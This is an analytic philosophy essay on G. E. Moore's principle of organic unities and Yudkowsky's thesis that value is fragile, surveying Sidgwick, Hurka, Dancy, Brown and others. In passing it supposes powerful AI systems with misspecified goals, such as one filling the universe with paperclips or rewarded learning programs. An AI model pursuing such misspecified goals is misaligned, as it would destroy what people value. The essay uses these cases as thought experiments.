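# Organic Unities and the Fragility of Value

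## The question: can value be fragile without being subjective?

The fragility of value is the idea that a good state of affairs can lose most or all of its worth when it loses one feature, even if the rest stays the same. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, who defended the idea in the essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). The British philosopher G. E. Moore had argued in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He also held that what is good does not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. If he was right on both counts, a good state might be fragile in something like Yudkowsky's sense for reasons that have nothing to do with human preferences.

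Yudkowsky holds that the far future, especially one in the hands of powerful artificial minds, will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit, in detail, human morals and "metamorals" (roughly, the standards by which people judge and revise their morals). As part of this thesis, he claims that human value has several dimensions and that for at least two of them, though not all, losing just that dimension would leave the future empty.

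Yudkowsky gives the example of boredom, by which he means the human desire not to do the same thing over and over. A mind with almost all of human morality but without this desire could settle on one highly optimised experience and replay it until the end of time, across as much of space as it can reach. Yudkowsky judges that future dull and pointless, even if each replay is as good as any moment a human has had. He thinks such a mind is plausible because the human appetite for novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of our evolution, and most agents that pursue a goal efficiently would explore for a while, find the best available option and then stick to it.

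In Yudkowsky's other case, an agent values everything that humans value except subjective experience. This "nonsentient optimizer" makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. He doesn't know whether such an agent is possible, but he thinks a universe with no one to witness it might as well not exist. He also describes the reverse, a mind that feels as if it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but has done none of these things. He thinks that future would be dull too. Yet he allows that a mind that pursued both the feelings and the things they are about would make a good future. So the value seems to depend on having the discoveries and the enjoyment together.

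All this can easily be read as a claim about human tastes. Yudkowsky imagines an opponent who reads it that way and objects that the future might look bad to someone with "provincial human values" while its inhabitants find great value in goals of their own. He replies that he would welcome a strange and rich alien civilisation, but that losing human values will instead produce a universe full of paperclips, his stock example of a pointless goal pursued with great competence. He adds that any standard for telling improvement from decay "would be physically represented in our brains, and our brains alone". Boredom is "just a particular algorithm that evolution coughed out into us". On this reading, the empty future fails to satisfy a demanding set of human wants, and value is fragile because those wants are so particular.

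Those lines do not settle whether value is subjective, because where a standard is represented does not determine what it is about. Arithmetic is also represented in human brains and artifacts, yet hardly anyone concludes that seven is prime because people want it to be. Similarly, the evolutionary origin of boredom explains why humans dislike repetition but leaves open whether repetition is worth disliking. Much of the essay also makes a causal claim, that valuable things come about only when some agent who values them sets out to make them. Someone who thinks goodness is independent of human wishes can consistently accept that claim.

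Perhaps the two cases instead show that the good itself is structured so that it fails when a part is missing. Endless replay would then be a poor future whoever was looking at it, and human boredom would be how we notice that it is poor, rather than what makes it poor. This reading implies that a civilisation that adored its one experience, and would not trade it for anything, would be wrong about its own future. Yudkowsky's opponent would call that judgement bigotry, and anyone who defends this reading needs to give the opponent an argument for it.

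### The terms

*Realism about value* is the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks or wants. For a realist, the agony of a trapped animal is bad even if every onlooker enjoys it. *Subjectivism about value* is the view that what is good depends on someone's attitudes, such as desires. On a simple version, novelty is good because people want it, and if nobody did, its absence would be no loss. Some philosophers use "subjectivism" more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, the word in metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and what makes them true) often names a thesis about language, that "Stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing". Yudkowsky's cases raise the wider question of whether attitudes of any sort make things good.

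A realist need not think that value could exist without minds. An act may be wrong only because of the pain it caused, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, and pain is mental, but that does not obviously make the wrongness a matter of opinion. The same point applies to the unfelt discoveries. If a discovery has great value only when somebody enjoys it, then its value depends on a conscious mind as one of the ingredients, but it need not depend on what anybody, including the person enjoying it, thinks of the whole arrangement. Enjoyment is an attitude, but a realist can count it as part of the good state without letting it decide whether the state is good. These two kinds of dependence on minds are easy to confuse in Yudkowsky's examples because the missing ingredients are so often mental.

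*Intrinsic value* is the value a thing has in itself, apart from its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates this by asking why it is good to help people in need. It is good because it is good that their needs be met, and that may be good because it brings them pleasure. Asked what is good about pleasure, one may be able to answer only that it just is good. On this account, pleasure has intrinsic value, and helping has value because of what it leads to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore also held that a thing's intrinsic value can depend only on the properties it has apart from its relations to other things.

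Value is often fragile because losing one good thing causes the loss of others. A diabetic who loses access to insulin will soon lose most of what is good in life, but only because of what insulin does in the body. Yudkowsky's cases are more puzzling because nothing breaks down afterwards. The mind that replays its one experience cannot get bored, so it does not suffer from the repetition. If the future is poor, then, it is poor in itself and not because of that mind's suffering.

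The simplest account of how the value of a whole depends on its parts is the *additive view*, on which the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, illustrates it with a human life, whose value would be the sum of the values of its days. A part is anything in the whole that could in principle be missing, such as an emotion, a belief or the variety among a set of experiences. *Holism about value* is the view that some valuable wholes differ in value from the sum of their parts. In one of Heathwood's examples, an ugly patch of colour can make a painting more beautiful. Philosophers call such wholes *organic unities*, a term they take from Moore.

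### Measuring the loss

To say that one missing part destroys "most" of the value is to compare two states, the original and the same state without the part, with everything else left as it was so far as possible. Write V(S) for the value of a good state S. The fraction lost when part p goes missing is

fraction lost = 1 − V(S without p) / V(S)

If a state is worth 100 with the part and 5 without it, the fraction lost is 0.95. The value of a state is *fragile* if removing some single part reduces that value by more than half. A fraction of 1 means nothing of value is left, which is how Yudkowsky describes his two futures, and a fraction above 1 means what remains is bad. The formula assumes that value has a real zero and comes in comparable amounts, as length and mass do, which is open to challenge.

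The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a whole made up of three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30. On the additive view, the whole is worth 60, and removing each good on its own would take away a sixth, a third and a half of that value. These fractions add up to 1 because each part contributes only its own share. An additive whole with no bad parts can therefore have at most one part whose removal takes away more than half the value, such as the largest of three goods worth 10, 20 and 300. Yudkowsky says that more than one single loss would empty the future of value, which the additive view rules out but holism allows.

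Suppose that a discovery nobody enjoys is worth 5, that the same enjoyment with no discovery behind it is worth 10, and that the two together are worth 100. (The figures are invented, and only their pattern matters.) Taking away the enjoyment removes 95 per cent of the value, and taking away the discovery removes 90 per cent. Losing either part therefore destroys most of the value, as Yudkowsky's claim requires, even though neither part is worth much by itself. Holism allows figures like these but does not require them, since a whole can differ only slightly from the sum of its parts.

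### Two other kinds of fragility

This sort of loss is easy to confuse with the damage done by misdescribing one's values. In *Complexity of value*, an entry on the wiki of the discussion site LessWrong, Yudkowsky supposes that an exact description of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes. He suggests that an AI working from only 950 of those bytes might produce none of the value, rather than 95 per cent of it. A shorter LessWrong text, also titled *Complexity of value*, uses the example of a phone number. Dialling nine of the ten digits correctly does not connect the caller to someone 90 per cent similar to a friend.

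In these examples, a piece is missing from a description, and that one omission can remove many parts from the world. In one of Yudkowsky's illustrations, an AI given its first instructions about happiness proposes to fill the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. That universe would have no friendship, art or people, so it would be worth little even if value were additive. A huge loss from a small mistake in the instructions is therefore no evidence that the good itself is fragile. The boredom case involves both kinds of omission. A desire is missing from the mind and, as a result, variety is missing from the future, but only the variety is part of the state whose value is in question.

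"Fragility" also has an established use in the study of ancient ethics. In *The Fragility of Goodness*, Nussbaum (1986) examined Greek ideas about moral luck. Her concern was that many parts of a good life are vulnerable to events outside a person's control. How vulnerable a part is to loss is separate from how much value would be lost with it. A person can be very likely to lose something whose loss would matter little, and a state that nothing threatens could still depend on a single ingredient for all its value.

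The definition of fragile value does not mention anybody's attitudes, and either realism or subjectivism can be combined with either the additive view or holism. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian philosopher whose realism was close to Moore's, thought pleasure the only ultimate good. A realist who agrees with him and simply adds up pleasures will think that a world with one fewer pleasure is worse by just the value of that pleasure. A subjectivist's wants may add up in the same way, or she may want discovery and delight together but care for neither alone, in which case what is good on her view is both fragile and subjective. Moore combined realism with holism. This is consistent, so value could be both fragile and independent of what anyone wants. Whether any actual good is like this is harder to say, and depends first on what Moore's principle commits its defenders to.

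## Moore's principle of organic unities

Moore states his principle as a warning against adding up the values of the parts, because the value of a whole bears "no regular proportion" to their sum. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, he is certain that two good things can form a whole worth immensely more than their sum, and that a good thing and an indifferent one can form a whole worth immensely more than the good thing alone. He is equally certain that two bad things can form a whole much worse than the sum of their badness. It seems to him that indifferent things alone might form a whole of great value. He is less sure that adding something bad can improve a good whole, but he thinks ethics has to allow for the possibility.

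In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore concludes that most things that are good or bad in themselves are organic unities, though his principle does not imply that every whole is one.

### The consciousness of beauty

Moore's main example is someone's awareness of a beautiful object. He thinks this awareness is very good, whereas the object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and he notes that most people think it then has none. His view of the unseen object's value changed, though the example requires only that this value be small. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in one chapter of *Principia Ethica* that a beautiful world without minds would be better than an ugly one, said later in the book that beauty on its own has little value at most, and by 1912 had implicitly denied that it has any.

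Someone who holds the additive view will naturally say that the awareness supplies the missing value. Moore replies that awareness also occurs in many wholes that are not especially good. A person can be aware of a blank wall, for instance, and this seems to be worth very little. The additive view could explain that if the wall were bad enough to cancel out the value of the awareness, but a wall can be almost perfectly neutral. So the awareness must be worth little too. Suppose that awareness of the wall is worth 2 and the wall itself 0, which leaves 2 for the awareness. If an unseen painting is worth 1, the additive view puts awareness of the painting at 3. Moore judges it to be vastly better than that, say 100, and the sum does not account for the other 97. (These figures are invented, like all those below.)

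This argument assumes that awareness is worth the same in front of the painting as in front of the wall, which Moore argues for separately. It also assumes that the same awareness is present in both cases, but seeing a painting's beauty may be a different state of mind from looking at a wall, and may be worth a great deal by itself. Hurka (2003), in *Moore in the Middle*, raises a related objection to Moore's fuller account of aesthetic appreciation, which divides it into an awareness of beautiful qualities and an emotion towards them. Hurka thinks that an emotion directed at a particular object is a single thing, so its value doesn't come from combining two parts. He accepts that there are organic unities elsewhere, but the objection weakens this example, since how much value appears only in the combination depends on how one divides up the whole. Moore wrote that the case shows what he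 means by an organic whole whether or not it really is one.

### What a part contributes

Moore distinguishes between what is necessary as a means to a good and what is necessary as a part of it. A visitor looking at a painting in a gallery needs the lamp that lights it only because of how light and eyes work. If the laws of nature were different, exactly the same good might exist without any lamp. But that good is a whole made up of the painting and the visitor's awareness of it, so it could not exist without the painting under any laws of nature. The diabetic's insulin is a means, like the lamp, while the variety missing from Yudkowsky's endless replay is more like the painting.

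Moore also claims that a necessary part may have no more intrinsic value than the lamp does. He calls this feature of organic wholes paradoxical. If the whole is good and its existence includes the existence of the part, it seems natural to infer that the part's existence is good too. Moore compares this inference to arguing that, because the number of two stones is two, each stone must be two. On his view, a part has exactly the same value inside a whole as outside it.

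The part's existence can nevertheless be far more desirable in one setting than in another, because in some settings it helps to make up a better whole. Removing a worthless part from a good whole may therefore do enormous damage. Moore can describe this damage without crediting the part with any value, because the value belonged to the whole, which no longer exists.

### Three meanings of "organic"

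Moore borrowed the word "organic" from philosophers influenced by Hegel, and he complained that they used it for three different properties without saying how these were related. Moore meant only one of these, that the values of the parts do not add up to the value of the whole. He used the example of the human body to distinguish it from the other two.

Many organs in a body keep each other alive. This mutual causal dependence implies nothing about value, since two worthless things can also sustain each other. A part and its whole cannot depend on each other in this way, because the whole includes the part, so a part that caused the whole would have to cause itself. But the value of a whole can depend on a part without any such causal link. For example, a picture might lose its value without certain patches of paint, even though those patches do nothing to keep the others in existence.

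According to the Hegelian doctrine, a part would not be what it is outside its whole, and so has no meaning apart from that whole. Moore thinks this contradicts itself. To say "this arm is part of that body", one must be able to think of the arm as distinct from its being part of the body. If belonging to the body were part of what the arm is, the body would be a part of its own part.

Defenders of the doctrine could say that a severed arm is no longer really an arm. Moore agrees that a dead arm differs from a living one, but he denies that one thing has changed its nature by leaving the body. The dead arm shares some constituents with the living arm, and these are unchanged. The living arm's other properties no longer exist. They disappeared because of how bodies work, and we can imagine without contradiction an arm that kept them after separation.

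He also suggests how the confusion arose. An arm may matter a great deal as part of a body and not at all by itself, so people say that the same arm has more value in the body. But things that differ in value must differ in some other way, so they conclude that the arm in the body is a different thing. Moore rejects the initial claim that the arm has more value in the body, because the extra value does not belong to the arm.

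The principle was not new. Hurka points out that the British Idealist F. H. Bradley had stated it in *Ethical Studies*, and that Hastings Rashdall, a contemporary who shared much of Moore's ethics, described Moore's version as "a new and striking way of stating a very old truth". Hurka agrees with Rashdall but thinks the restatement mattered a great deal. Many Idealists believed that values which depend on wholes cannot be worked out systematically. Moore showed that one could accept the principle without believing either this or that parts change their nature when they enter a whole.

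The German philosopher Franz Brentano is less clearly a forerunner. Moore's review of his book, *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1903), praised it as "a far better discussion of the most fundamental principles of Ethics" than any other he knew. Baldwin (1999), in *La valeur intrinsèque chez Brentano et Moore*, lists the principle of organic unity among the views the two men shared, though he notes that Moore read the book only after finishing his own. But Hurka says that Brentano's book contains a "principle of summation" that rules out organic unities. Hurka is probably right, since Moore also thought that Brentano had implicitly denied the principle of organic unity. Brentano did share Moore's belief that many different kinds of things are good and that ethical truths are objective, but he explained the good as whatever merits "correct love", whereas Moore thought that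 goodness could not be explained in terms of anything else.

### Value as a whole and value on the whole

If the parts keep their own values, any extra value has to belong to something else, and Moore assigns it to the whole. In *The Ideal* he distinguishes the value a thing has "as a whole", which arises only from the combination of its parts, from its value "on the whole", which is the total. Suppose that two parts have values a and b on their own, and that their combination has the value c as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy then gives Moore's view as

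value on the whole = a + b + c

The total is still a sum, but it includes a term that belongs to neither part. In the example of the painting, a is 1, b is 2 and c is 97. When the parts are worth this little, c is nearly the same as the total, and Moore says the distinction between the two matters only when some part is very good or very bad in itself. He thinks it explains a difference between classical and romantic styles of art. The classical artist aims for the greatest possible value as a whole, while the romantic artist gives up some of that value to make one part magnificent, and their results can be equally good.

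Moore's other illustration is the retributive idea that it can be better, quite apart from any deterrent effect, for a wicked person to suffer than to go unpunished. He regards wickedness and pain as evils, and the pain does not become good because someone deserves it. What is good is the combination. With invented numbers, the possibilities might look like this:

| State of affairs | Wickedness | Pain | Value as a whole | Value on the whole |
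|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wickedness without punishment | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Pain without wickedness | 0 | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Wickedness with moderate punishment | −10 | −8 | +12 | −6 |
| Wickedness with extreme punishment | −10 | −30 | +12 | −28 |

Moderate punishment produces a state that is less bad than the wickedness or the pain would be alone, but still bad. This is the pattern Moore describes, and he sees no reason to think that wickedness and pain ever add up to something positively good. But he infers that where one evil already exists, it may be worth creating another for the sake of the whole they form. This holds only if the pain is not too intense, as the last row shows. He sometimes makes only the weaker claim that punished wickedness is better than unpunished wickedness, which requires the combination to be worth more than 8. If it were worth 9, the total would be −9, better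 than the wickedness alone but worse than the pain alone.

The formula will not persuade anyone who thinks that deserved pain is just more pain. Moore allows that c is the difference between the value of the whole and the sum of the values of its parts, so one can always choose c to fit what one already believes about the whole. Hurka quotes a complaint that Moore's account of retribution "merely restates what the retributivist has to explain". He replies that principles like Moore's are meant to show how the elements of a moral view fit together rather than to derive the view from something deeper. That is a fair description, but it means that assigning a large c cannot be evidence that a good is fragile. The evidence has to come from judgements about the whole and about each part on its own.

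### Isolation and the reply to Sidgwick

Moore makes those judgements by imagining each thing existing "in absolute isolation" and asking whether its existence would be good, and how good. This prevents two mistakes. One is to treat something as good in itself because people cannot do without it. Moore thinks freedom is an example, since a world that contained only freedom would have no value. The other is to assume that if one part of a good whole has no value, all the value must lie in the remaining parts.

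In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore accuses Sidgwick of making this second mistake. Sidgwick had argued that things such as the contemplation of beauty are not desirable in themselves once one sets aside the consciousness that goes with them, and he concluded that pleasure is the only ultimate good. As Moore understands the argument, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The enjoyment of beauty, which consists of contemplating something beautiful and taking pleasure in it, is very good.
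2. The contemplation has no value without the pleasure.
3. If a whole is good and one of its two parts has no value by itself, then all the value of the whole belongs to the other part.
4. Therefore, all the value of enjoying beauty belongs to the pleasure.

Moore accepts premise 1 and grants premise 2 for the sake of argument. Sidgwick also needs premise 3, which is false if there are organic wholes. Suppose that the contemplation alone is worth 0, the pleasure alone 2 and the two together 100. Premises 1 and 2 are then true, but nearly all the value of the whole belongs to neither part. The pleasure could even be worth 0 by itself. Even if Sidgwick is right that nothing is good without pleasure, it follows only that pleasure is a necessary part of every good thing, not that it is the only good or even a good at all.

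Sidgwick had isolated the contemplation but not the pleasure, so Moore asks his readers to imagine a consciousness of pleasure and nothing else, without even an awareness of being conscious. He is confident that nobody would think this very desirable, however much of it there was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1912 that a hedonist must prefer a world containing only pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, the enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities, and he found this absurd.

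The logical half of this reply is much stronger than the half that relies on isolation. Moore needs only the possibility of organic wholes to show that Sidgwick's conclusion does not follow. But he can show that the conclusion is false only if his readers agree that isolated pleasure is worth little, and a committed hedonist may not. The thought experiment is also hard to carry out, because someone who tries to imagine pleasure and nothing else may instead imagine and judge the life of a person who is missing out on everything else.

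A part can be necessary to a good whole and still be worth a great deal by itself. Hurka finds the reply to Sidgwick compelling but thinks Moore goes wrong when he treats knowledge in a similar way. Moore says that people overrate knowledge because it is a necessary part of other goods, such as admiring a beautiful thing that really exists, and that it has little or no value alone. But Hurka points out that many people would say it is good to understand the laws of nature whether or not one is admiring anything. Only a separate judgement about the value of knowledge by itself could show they are mistaken.

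Bradley had anticipated the reply to Sidgwick too. In a passage from *Appearance and Reality* that Hurka quotes, he grants that one can single out a factor without which everything else is worthless, but says it would be "most surely illogical" to conclude that this factor is the only good thing. Likewise, even if Yudkowsky's universe of discoveries that nobody experiences is worthless, conscious experience need not be all that matters.

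### Why a part cannot change its value

Moore's claim that a part keeps the same value inside a whole follows from his account of intrinsic value, which he set out in full only later, in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* (Moore 1922). There he says that a kind of value is intrinsic if whether a thing has it, and how much it has, "depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing in question". It follows that the same thing cannot have different amounts of intrinsic value at different times or in different circumstances, and that anything exactly like it must have the same amount.

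The "must" here is stronger than a law of nature. Moore means that an exact duplicate of a thing would have the same value even in a universe with different laws, just as an exact duplicate of a yellow patch would be yellow there. He admits that he cannot say what sort of necessity this is, since he does not see how to derive it from logic. He also thinks that goodness, unlike yellowness, is not itself an intrinsic property. One could describe a thing's intrinsic properties completely without mentioning that it was good, even though its goodness depends only on those properties.

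Moore argues that no subjective property meets this condition, so if goodness is intrinsic, it isn't subjective. If a thing is good because he has a certain feeling towards it, an exact duplicate could exist in a universe where he had never been born, and the duplicate would not be good. The same problem arises if goodness depends on the feelings of people in general, or on what they would feel if they encountered the thing, because those would be different in some possible universe.

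A subjectivist can accept this conditional and deny that goodness is intrinsic, and Moore's definition gives her no reason to do otherwise. She might also say that "good" means whatever would please people as they actually are, under the laws that actually hold. A duplicate in a universe without people would still be the sort of thing that pleases actual people, so goodness of this kind seems to pass Moore's test while depending on attitudes. Moore had argued more directly against subjectivism in *Ethics* (1912). Its chapter *Intrinsic Value* opens by recalling his conclusion that to call an action right is not to say that any being, human or non-human, has some attitude towards it. One of his arguments there, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that "I approve of this" and "I disapprove of this" can both be true when different people say them, so a view on which moral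 judgements merely report approval cannot account for moral disagreement. The encyclopedia adds that he largely took realism for granted.

The converse does not hold, because value could be objective without being intrinsic. Moore imagines a theory on which "better" means "better fitted to survive". One type of human being could then be better than another as a matter of fact, whatever anyone felt about it, but a change of climate could reverse the ranking. Moore thinks that people who insist that goodness is objective would dislike this theory as much as any subjective one, and he concludes that they really want to defend the claim that goodness is intrinsic.

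This stricter claim implies that a part keeps its intrinsic value when it enters a whole, provided its intrinsic nature stays the same. The part acquires new relations to other things, but these need not alter its intrinsic nature. A patch of colour with a red ring around it may be exactly like a patch without one. The whole has an intrinsic nature of its own, which includes the way its parts are related, so it can have value that none of them has. The argument would fail if, as some philosophers believed, every difference in a thing's relations made a difference to its nature. Moore replies that one could then know, without looking, that no patch seen only by one person is exactly like any patch seen only by another, and he thinks it obvious that nobody can know this in advance.

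Realism alone does not lead to this result. The philosopher A. C. Ewing, who accepted much of Moore's metaethics, argued that a better theory would let intrinsic goodness depend on some of a thing's relations, and Hurka also thinks Moore's restriction was a mistake. A realist who drops it can say that awareness is worth little in front of a wall and a great deal in front of a painting, whatever anyone thinks. She then need not assign the extra value to the whole.

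## Three accounts of where the extra value lies

Suppose that Mary is in pain and John enjoys the thought of it. Pleasure seems to be a good thing, so on the additive view John's enjoyment should make the situation slightly better than if he had felt nothing. To many people it seems to make the situation worse. If Mary's pain is worth −20 and John's being pleased is worth +5, the sum is −15, but the whole situation seems worse than the pain alone, say −30. (These figures are only for illustration, and so are the others in this section.)

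Moore attributes the missing −15 to the combination. Kant and several later philosophers would say instead that a pleasure like John's is not good. In *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, Zimmerman (2015) defends the additive view by arguing that "being pleased" is too incomplete a state to have any value, so it cannot contribute +5.

In *The Ideal*, Moore gives two reasons to think that the extra badness is real and that people who condemn John aren't just thinking of Mary's pain. First, if the pain stays the same and John's delight increases, the situation gets worse, whereas the additive view implies that it improves. Second, cruelty seems to Moore just as odious when the pain is imaginary. If Mary is well and John only believes that she is suffering, there is no pain to condemn, but his pleasure still seems bad. So John's malicious pleasure has its own value,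 separate from that of any pain Mary feels. In the example, the pleasure is worth −10 and the pain −20.

Zimmerman points out that calling John's pleasure bad in this sense means that the world is worse for containing it, though John may still be better off. The three accounts are for people who accept this judgement, not for a hedonist who rejects it because they think every pleasure makes the world better.

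### Moore: the combination is bad

On Moore's account, John's being pleased is worth +5 here, as it would be anywhere else. The combination of his pleasure and the thought of Mary's suffering is worth −15 as a whole, so the malicious pleasure is worth −10 on the whole. Zimmerman uses these figures to illustrate the view. Adding Mary's pain brings the total to −30.

The −15 cannot be a fixed penalty if Moore is right that greater delight makes things worse. Suppose John's pleasure doubles to +10. The malicious pleasure will be worse than before only if the combination is worth less than −20. The badness of the combination must therefore increase by more than the goodness of the pleasure does.

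Moore would probably have put the value of the pleasure lower than 5. He doubts that an emotion completely isolated from its object has any value, and he is sure it does not have much. He also observes that emotions essential to the greatest goods can also be essential to the worst evils. So his account requires only that John's pleasure be no worse in this setting than in others, not that it be an important good.

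The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described such cases in terms of defeat. When a larger evil outweighs a good part, both still count towards the total. When the good part is *defeated*, the whole is worse than that part, though no other part need be bad enough to outweigh it. Zimmerman distinguishes three degrees of defeat, which he calls mitigation, nullification and inversion. In mitigation, the whole is good but less good than the part. In nullification it has no goodness, and in inversion it is bad. If Moore is right about John, his case is one of inversion.

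A problem with Moore's account is that it implies something good happens when John gloats. Zimmerman accepts the common view that if a thing is good as an end, it is fitting to have some favourable attitude towards it for its own sake, but he finds nothing to celebrate in John's pleasure. A defender of Moore could reply that the fitting attitude is very slight and that horror at the whole will overwhelm it, but Zimmerman objects that even a slightly favourable attitude is out of place.

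### Conditional value: the pleasure is not good here

Heathwood describes Kant as holding that happiness is good only in a person with a good will. If John lacks a good will, neither his gloating nor his pleasure in his lunch is good, since Kant's condition concerns the person's character and not the object of the pleasure. A narrower condition would be that a pleasure is good unless it is pleasure in something bad. Only the gloating would then lose its value.

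Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher influenced by Kant, gave views of this kind a clearer vocabulary. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1983) argues that philosophers often confuse the distinction between what is good as an end and what is good as a means with the distinction between what is good unconditionally and what is good only under some condition. Anyone who confuses them will think that if a thing is good only when it is pleasant, it must be a mere means to pleasure. Separating them allows us to say that some things are good as ends, but only under certain conditions. For example, an innocent pleasure might be good as an end, but only because its object is innocent.

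This value depends on more than a thing's own nature, so Moore would not have called it intrinsic. Many philosophers speak instead of *final value*, the value something has as an end, whether or not that value depends on its relations to other things. Zimmerman uses the term for this reason.

Korsgaard asked whether things can be good as ends because people take an interest in them. Value of that sort does depend on attitudes, but the conditions on a thing's value need not be attitudes. Langton (2007) argues that value can depend on a thing's relations and still be objective, as Moore allowed. John's pleasure is spoiled because it is pleasure in suffering, and that would still be true if every onlooker admired him for it.

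Jonathan Dancy takes conditional value further than Kant did. In *Are there organic unities?* (2003), he argues that even intrinsic value can vary with context, so he rejects Moore's restriction instead of calling the variable value something else. Tuck explains in a master's thesis that, for Dancy, any feature of a situation might alter the value of something in it. On this view the feature could be neither good nor bad, whereas Kant's condition, a good will, is itself good.

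With the figures above, a defender of conditional value can say that John's being pleased is worth +5 in most settings and −10 in this one. Adding Mary's pain at −20 again gives a total of −30, with no extra value to assign to the combination.

But one could also leave the pleasure at +5 and say that Mary's pain is worth −35 because someone is enjoying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* asks why the pleasure should become bad instead of the pain becoming worse, and credits the question to the philosopher Campbell Brown. Moore doesn't need to answer it, because he attributes the badness to the two together. The imaginary case suggests one answer for Dancy. If John is wrong and Mary isn't in pain, there is no pain whose value could fall, yet his pleasure is just as bad, so it makes sense to locate the change in the pleasure. This answer works because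 the badness remains when one part is absent. It isn't available when a good needs both of its parts, as the enjoyment of a discovery may, and it is then hard to see why one part should be credited with the extra value and not the other.

### The same totals

Hurka showed in 1998 that Moore's account and the conditional account can always agree about the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reasoning in a simple form. Moore's total is a + b + c, where c belongs to the combination. A defender of conditional value can reach the same figure by saying that, inside the whole, the part worth a comes to be worth a + c:

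(a + c) + b = a + b + c

The translation also works in reverse. If the parts are worth a′ and b′ inside the whole, Moore can keep their original values and set c equal to (a′ − a) + (b′ − b). For John's pleasure, a is +5 and a′ is −10. The thought of Mary's pain is worth 0 both inside and outside the whole, so c is −15.

Judging how good or bad a whole is therefore gives no reason to prefer either account. Hurka nevertheless thinks that each explains some cases better, because they imply different appropriate feelings towards the parts. His clearest example in Moore's favour is deserved punishment. On the conditional account, a wicked person's pain changes from bad to good, so the right response would be simple joy. That seems wrong even to many people who believe in retribution. They think one should be satisfied that justice is being done and also sorry that someone is in pain, which makes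 sense if the pain is still bad and the good lies in its combination with the person's wickedness.

The same test gives the opposite result for John. If his pleasure stayed good, the right response would be to condemn his gloating while being a little glad that he is enjoying himself. Few people feel any gladness is called for, and on the conditional account there is nothing to be glad about. Hurka also prefers conditional value for some cases of beauty. When we admire a beautiful object we treat it as good, which looks like a mistake if the object itself has no value even while someone is admiring it. This argument is less convincing, because people admire a clever chess move without supposing that the move is good as an end.

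These feelings are evidence of where the value lies only if they track it, and someone might be sorry about deserved pain out of ordinary sympathy. The agreement about totals matters more for fragility, because if the two accounts assign the same totals before and after a part is lost, they must agree on whether the value was fragile.

### Brown's model and the dispute with Dancy

Brown set out the difference between Moore and Dancy formally. Brown (2007), in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values*, starts from two conditions on how to evaluate parts and wholes. Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, reproduces the notation, in which V(x) is the value of x taken as a whole and V_w(x) is the value of x considered as a part of w. For a whole w made up of two parts that do not overlap, x and y, the conditions amount to this:

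- *Invariabilism:* V_w(x) = V(x), and V_w(y) = V(y). A part has the same value in every setting.
- *Additivism:* V(w) = V_w(x) + V_w(y). The value of the whole is the sum of the values that the parts have in it.

Substituting the first condition into the second gives V(w) = V(x) + V(y). Brown calls this *atomism*, the view that the value of any whole is the sum of the values its parts have on their own. If atomism is true, John's malicious pleasure is worth +5, since his being pleased is worth +5 and the thought of Mary's pain is worth 0. Brown considers atomism absurd, so at least one of the conditions must be false. Moore rejects additivism, and Dancy rejects invariabilism.

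Dancy's position is a little more complicated, as Fletcher explains, because Dancy also restricts additivism. He thinks that a part can contribute less value to a whole than it has there, but never more. This is plausible if some wholes are more than collections. In a mere collection of goods, each item adds its full value to the total, but a more unified whole might contain a good part that adds nothing to the value of the whole. Moore allows a part to contribute either less or more value than it has, and he needs the second possibility to explain how a splendid whole can have worthless parts.

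Brown argues that Moore made the better choice, partly because it is simpler. He writes that variable values "supply more values than we can use". We need to know how good a state of affairs is by itself. If we also say how good it is as a part of each larger state, we add a long list of values that have no further use.

Fletcher replies that Moore's theory is no simpler than Dancy's once it gets the cases right. His example is a man who enjoys believing that someone admires him. Suppose that the enjoyment is worth +5, and that the other person's attitude is worth +5 if it is admiration, 0 if it is indifference and −5 if it is loathing. Moore might then value the three resulting wholes at +20, +3 and −10, instead of the sums +10, +5 and 0. But Fletcher thinks most people would say that the man's enjoyment is itself better when the belief is true. Moore's defenders contradict this judgement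 if they insist that the enjoyment always has the same value. If they say that the judgement is really about the larger wholes, they need three objects to evaluate, one for each attitude, while Dancy gives a single object three different values.

Fletcher adds that the move to larger wholes may misdescribe what people are judging. When we learn that someone who was punished was innocent, we seem to change our minds about the same infliction of pain rather than start evaluating something else. He does not regard this as decisive, but it is a fair challenge to the claim that Moore's theory explains our judgements as they stand. On simplicity he claims only a draw, which seems right. Dancy has to evaluate the larger wholes too, as Moore's defenders could object, but he need not treat their values as basic where he can derive them from the values of their parts in context.

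Dancy gives a different argument against Moore, based on his belief that values and reasons are essentially linked, so that where something is valuable there is reason to care about it. Suppose a part is worthless on its own, but an excellent whole would be lost without it. There seems to be a strong reason to protect the part, yet Moore says that it is as worthless inside the whole as outside it. According to Tuck, Dancy complains that Moore's parts contribute value they "have not got", which breaks the link. Dancy thinks that if there is strong reason to care about the part when it belongs to the whole, it must be valuable there. He does not make this complaint about a part that contributes less than its full value, because the reasons to care about it can weaken to match.

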